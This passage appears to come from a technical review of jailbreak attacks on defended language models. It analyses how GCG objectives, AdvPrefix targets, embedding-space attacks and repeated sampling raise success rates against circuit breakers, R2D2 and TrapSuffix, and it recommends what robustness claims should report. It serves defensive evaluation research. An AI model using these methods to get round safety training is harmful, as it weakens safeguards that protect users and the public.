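The average over ten test conditions fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The model's score on a benchmark of ordinary conversation barely changed, but its refusal rate on real users' harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

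The prefilling result suggests why the affirmative target tests this defence poorly. Prefilling estimates P(harm given prefix), which fell from about 85% to 3% for the openings that Zou and colleagues used. So a suffix that made such an opening certain would get a harmful answer only about 3% of the time, unless it also changed what came next. The embedding attack also aimed at an affirmative opening, so the original evaluation varied the search method and the attacker's access much more than the objective.

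### Changing only the objective, or nearly so

Geisler and colleagues attacked the same defended model with GCG under several objectives. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the attack's success that the defence removed.

| What GCG optimizes | Undefended Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the affirmative target | 35% | 2% | 94% |
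| Likelihood of an AdvPrefix target | 70% | 14% | 80% |
| Scored answers, affirmative seed | 73% | 23% | 68% |
| Scored answers, AdvPrefix seed | 81% | 48% | 41% |
| Scored answers, seed from an earlier success | – | 50% (subset) | – |

The defence seems to stop nearly every attack that would otherwise succeed under the usual objective, but it stops fewer than half under the strongest objective tested on both models.

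The abstract reports an increase from 2% to 50%, but the two figures cover different sets of requests. For the 50%, Geisler and colleagues seeded the attack with the most harmful answer from a successful attack on the undefended model, so they could test only requests they had already broken there. They don't make clear whether these are the requests broken by ordinary GCG (35% of 200) or by the scored-answer attack with an affirmative seed (73%). The 50% amounts to about 35 successes in the first case and about 73 in the second. Even if every other request had failed, the rate over all 200 would be 17.5% or 36.5%, respectively. The 48% with AdvPrefix seeds does not have this restriction, so it is the better figure to quote.

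The 14% also appears to cover the full set of 200 requests. Geisler and colleagues used 50 requests for their ablations and don't say how many they used for the AdvPrefix comparison. But that comparison includes success rates of 67% and 81% on the undefended model, and 50 requests can produce only even percentages. If they used all 200, the attack succeeded on 28 requests with the AdvPrefix targets and on 4 with the affirmative target.

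That rise from 2% to 14% is the cleanest evidence in the table, because only the target text changed while the search and the number of steps stayed the same. It may understate what a fixed target can do, because AdvPrefix chose those openings by checking how the undefended model continued after them. Running the same check on the defended model could have ruled out openings after which its answers break down.

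The 14% and 48% results use the same AdvPrefix text with different objectives, but the 48% run also differs in two other ways. Scoring answers can make each step about ten times slower, and the judge helps choose the final prompt. Geisler and colleagues' equal-time comparison covered only undefended models, so extra compute could explain part of the increase.

### Answers that turn into stuttering

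Geisler and colleagues point out that the defended model often starts to stutter late in its answers. The success rates with 128-token answers (21% with the affirmative seed and 47% with the AdvPrefix seed) are almost the same as with 512 tokens, so HarmBench's classifier would probably label most of the successful answers harmful from their first 128 tokens alone. A guide could therefore count as a success even if it becomes repetitive after the first paragraph and is of little use to anyone.

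Beyer, Scholten and colleagues got a very different result in their sampling study. On Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, scoring answers raised GCG's success rate only from 3% to 4% with one sample per request. They used StrongREJECT as the judge and half as many steps. StrongREJECT emphasizes how useful an answer is, so it would penalize stuttering, but the shorter search could also account for much of the difference. Nobody has scored the same answers with both judges, so changing the objective could raise the success rate against this defence by anywhere from one percentage point to more than twenty. No outside group has run a similar check on the gain from AdvPrefix targets.

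### Access and attempts as rival explanations

Other re-tests raised the success rate without changing the objective. A model converts each input token into a vector, called an embedding, and an embedding-space attack optimizes those vectors directly. It can take small gradient steps, and the final vectors don't have to match real tokens, so the result usually can't be typed as a prompt. The attacker needs the model's weights and control over the software that runs it. Zou and colleagues included this attack as a proxy for the worst case and called the threat model unrealistically strong.

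Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated that test on Llama 3 8B. A different optimizer and starting point raised the success rate from 9.6% to 51.7%, and generating 20 answers per request raised it to 100%. They don't list a change of objective among their modifications.

Judge errors could explain some of the increase in the last step, but probably not most of it. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless answer, a request with 20 harmless answers would have an 18% chance of at least one false success. Across the 48.3% of requests that were still unbroken, this would add about nine percentage points, compared with the measured increase of 48.

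This result is strong evidence against the idea that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful answers, since suitable input vectors could still elicit one for every request tested. It doesn't show that a text prompt could do the same. The result also shows that an affirmative target can be good enough when the search has this much freedom, possibly because unrestricted vectors that make the answer's opening likely can also influence the rest of it. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that some ordinary suffixes do this to a lesser extent.

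Many attempts achieved much less when the prompts were real text and came from attacks on a different model. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write suffixes, using millions of examples that had worked on Llama 2 7B Chat. With 200 suffixes per request, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 95 of 100 test requests, counting only answers that two judges both considered harmful. After Kumar and colleagues trained circuit breakers into the same model, the attack succeeded on none of the 100. Across all 520 AdvBench requests, many of which had also supplied training data for the suffix writer, it succeeded on 10, and 65 of the 104,000 suffixes worked, or about one in 1,600.

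The main re-tests differ in what they changed.

| Change from the earlier test | Objective changed? | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrefix target in GCG | Yes | 2% | 14% |
| Scored answers in GCG, affirmative seed | Yes | 2% | 23% |
| New optimizer and starting point, embedding attack | No | 9.6% | 51.7% |
| 20 answers per request, embedding attack | No | 51.7% | 100% |
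| 200 suffixes per request from a trained suffix writer | No | – | 0% to 2% |

The last row is for Llama 2 and a separately trained version of the defence, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. It does suggest that extra attempts help little if the prompts were never adapted to the defended model. In the embedding attack, by contrast, the extra attempts were added to a search that already worked half the time.

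The objective also wasn't the deciding factor in attacks on Mistral 7B with circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues measured a 0% success rate for AutoDAN on their defended model. In the IRIS study, Huang, Shah and colleagues measured 70% on a Mistral 7B with circuit breakers for Liu's AutoDAN, which uses the ordinary likelihood objective, even though they had optimized the prompts on Llama 3. The requests, judges and settings differed, which might explain part of the gap, but the 0% result clearly described one configuration of the attack rather than a limit on what it could do.

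### Training against the usual attack

Some defences are designed around the same attack later used to test them. R2D2, for example, is a version of Mistral 7B trained against GCG suffixes. In tests by Zou and colleagues, GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to R2D2, compared with 88.7% for a Mistral model with ordinary refusal training. PAIR's success rate was only slightly lower on R2D2, at 59.9% compared with 69.5%, and prefilling succeeded on 46.9% of requests to R2D2. PAIR and prefilling differ from GCG in more than their objectives, but these results show that most of R2D2's protection was specific to GCG.

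Another approach extends safety training beyond the first few tokens of the answer, because a model that has learned to refuse mainly in those tokens has little protection once an attack controls them. Qi, Panda and colleagues argued for this deeper training in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), which Geisler and colleagues cite when they criticize affirmative targets for being short. The "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B in the sampling study was trained this way.

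Such training directly lowers P(harm given prefix), so the affirmative target should become a worse proxy even if attacks can still elicit a harmful answer in other ways. The evidence from that Llama 2 model is mixed. Scoring answers raised GCG's success rate, but drawing 50 samples instead of one raised it more.

### Traps in the loss

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, make the attacker's loss itself part of the defence. They assume that the attacker lowers the negative log-likelihood of an affirmative target, and they fine-tune the model so that this loss leads the search astray. They first pick 100 "trap" suffixes that rarely occur in ordinary text. Four training terms then make these traps attractive but ineffective:

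- The first makes the target loss lower for suffixes with trap tokens than for random ones. Its formula is max(0, L(s′) − L(s) + 0.42), where L is GCG's loss, s is a random suffix and s′ is the same suffix with trap tokens put in. If L(s) is 2.5 and L(s′) is 2.4, the term equals 0.32, and it reaches zero when L(s′) falls to 2.08.
- The second pushes the loss of trap suffixes up, so that they don't become good enough to jailbreak the model.
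- The third changes the gradient so that trap tokens look like the best swaps, which affects GCG's shortlist.
- The fourth trains the model to answer trap suffixes with harmless text that isn't a refusal. An attack that watches for refusal phrases then stops too early.

The search therefore either stalls or finds a suffix that contains trap tokens, which the defender can detect. Du and colleagues count both outcomes as a successful defence. Their attack success rate includes only jailbreaks that escape detection, so it can't be compared with the other success rates here.

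The table gives the approximate number of broken requests out of 300 for each attack, converted from the paper's figures. This assumes that the reported counts cover all three models, with 100 requests each. The number of undetected jailbreaks supports this assumption, since it matches the paper's main results to within one.

| Attack | Undefended | Defended, all jailbreaks | Defended, undetected |
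|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 106 | 9 | 5 |
| Probe sampling | 91 | 5 | 4 |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 139 | 4 | 1 |
| JSAA | 256 | 15 | 5 |
| Transfer | 208 | 91 | 0 |

By the usual definition, the defended models have a success rate of about 8%, compared with 53% without the defence. The undetected jailbreaks alone give about 1%. (The abstract's "below 0.01%" seems to treat the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.)

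Nearly three quarters of the remaining jailbreaks come from Transfer. Du and colleagues describe this attack as removing superfluous constraints from the optimization, which closely resembles GJO's loosened target. The defence cut the success of the other four attacks by at least 90%, but not that of Transfer. This fits the idea that traps built around one target lose much of their effect when the target changes, but the comparison wasn't designed to test that. All 91 Transfer suffixes contained trap tokens, so the defence's detection still worked.

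Detection can also flag ordinary prompts. The defender flags any prompt that contains even one trap token. Du and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of ordinary prompts, which guarantees only that no more than 20% of them are flagged.

TrapSuffix also shows unusually clearly that the target loss can fall without the attack producing more harmful answers. Relative to its starting value, the loss fell further on the defended models than on the undefended ones, yet far fewer attacks succeeded. When AutoDAN attacked the defended models, all the answers it counted as successes on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B were harmless, as were 96% of those on Vicuna 13B. An attack guided by a good judge wouldn't have stopped at those answers.

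Du and colleagues ran two adaptive tests, both with GCG on Qwen 2.5 7B, and report no change of objective in either. In the first, the attacker knew between 20% and 100% of the traps and banned those from the suffix. In the second, the attacker knew all of them and ran the search for up to 4,000 steps. No attack succeeded in either test. These are sensible checks on whether the defence depends on secret traps or on a short search. However, running more steps on a loss that the defender has reshaped may only lead the attacker further in the wrong direction.

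The tests are also small and use a weak attack. On the undefended Qwen, GCG had succeeded on only 28% of requests, compared with 89% for Transfer and 94% for JSAA. The test with banned traps used 25 requests, and zero successes in 25 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11% at 95% confidence. In a separate test on 25 requests, Du and colleagues removed one or two of the four training terms at a time, and GCG still never succeeded, so the result can't show which part of the training stops the attack. A re-test that replaced the affirmative target with scored answers, or with openings chosen on the defended model, would be much more informative than running GCG for another few thousand steps.

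*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also bypass other defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. An adaptive attack can change the search, the starting point or the budget as well as the objective, so this finding supports re-testing but does not show how often the original attack failed because of its objective.

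### What a broken defence may still achieve

A defence that fails its strongest re-test can still be worth having. Circuit breakers lowered the success rate under every objective that Geisler and colleagues tested on both models, and under the strongest objective it fell from 81% to 48%. Reaching 48% also took more work than an ordinary GCG run, because the attacker needed a judge, slower steps and targets chosen in advance. This extra work matters little to someone who wants one harmful answer and has a spare graphics processor, but it matters more to someone who needs many answers or has to pay for each query.

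Most of these attacks also require the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private needs to consider embedding-space attacks on its own model only as a warning about what the model can still do.

The models in these re-tests have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. Their results are weak evidence about deployed systems that check requests and answers with separate models. In the comparison by Du and colleagues, screening prompts with a filter called WildGuard reduced the average success rate from 53% to below 1%, but required about 29 gigabytes of extra memory. Llama Guard, used in the same way, reduced it to 26%. None of those attacks optimized against the filter. Zou and colleagues similarly warn that they tested their detectors, which they built from a model's activations, only against attackers who didn't know the detectors existed. A filter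 needs its own adaptive test, with an objective that rewards getting past the filter and obtaining a harmful answer at the same time.

### What a robustness claim should report

The re-tests suggest that anyone who claims that a model is robust should report the following:

- The exact objective, including the target text. "GCG" alone is too vague, since changing the target raised its success rate against circuit breakers from 2% to 14%.
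- How the attack was adapted to the defence. Targets chosen on the undefended model, or suffixes that worked there, test transfer. Banning known trap tokens adapts the search but leaves the objective alone.
- The judge, whether it also guided the attack, and the results of a human check on a sample of answers. For circuit breakers, this should include how many successes turn into stuttering.
- The decoding settings and the length of the answers.
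- The number of requests, the number of prompts and answers tried on each, and any subset. The 50% against circuit breakers is easy to misread without that last detail.
- The compute for each attack, in time or operations as well as steps, including the cost of choosing targets and running the judge.
- Whether a lower loss led to more harm on the defended model.

Evaluators rarely report whether harmful answers become more common as the loss falls, though this is easy to check. An evaluator can save prompts from several points in the search, sample the same number of answers to each, and compare each prompt's loss with its share of harmful answers. If the loss falls and harmful answers become more common until the search stalls, a low final success rate may reflect real resistance or too small a budget, and a longer run can help distinguish them. If the loss falls but the share of harmful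 answers stays flat, a longer run with the same objective is unlikely to reveal much about the defence.
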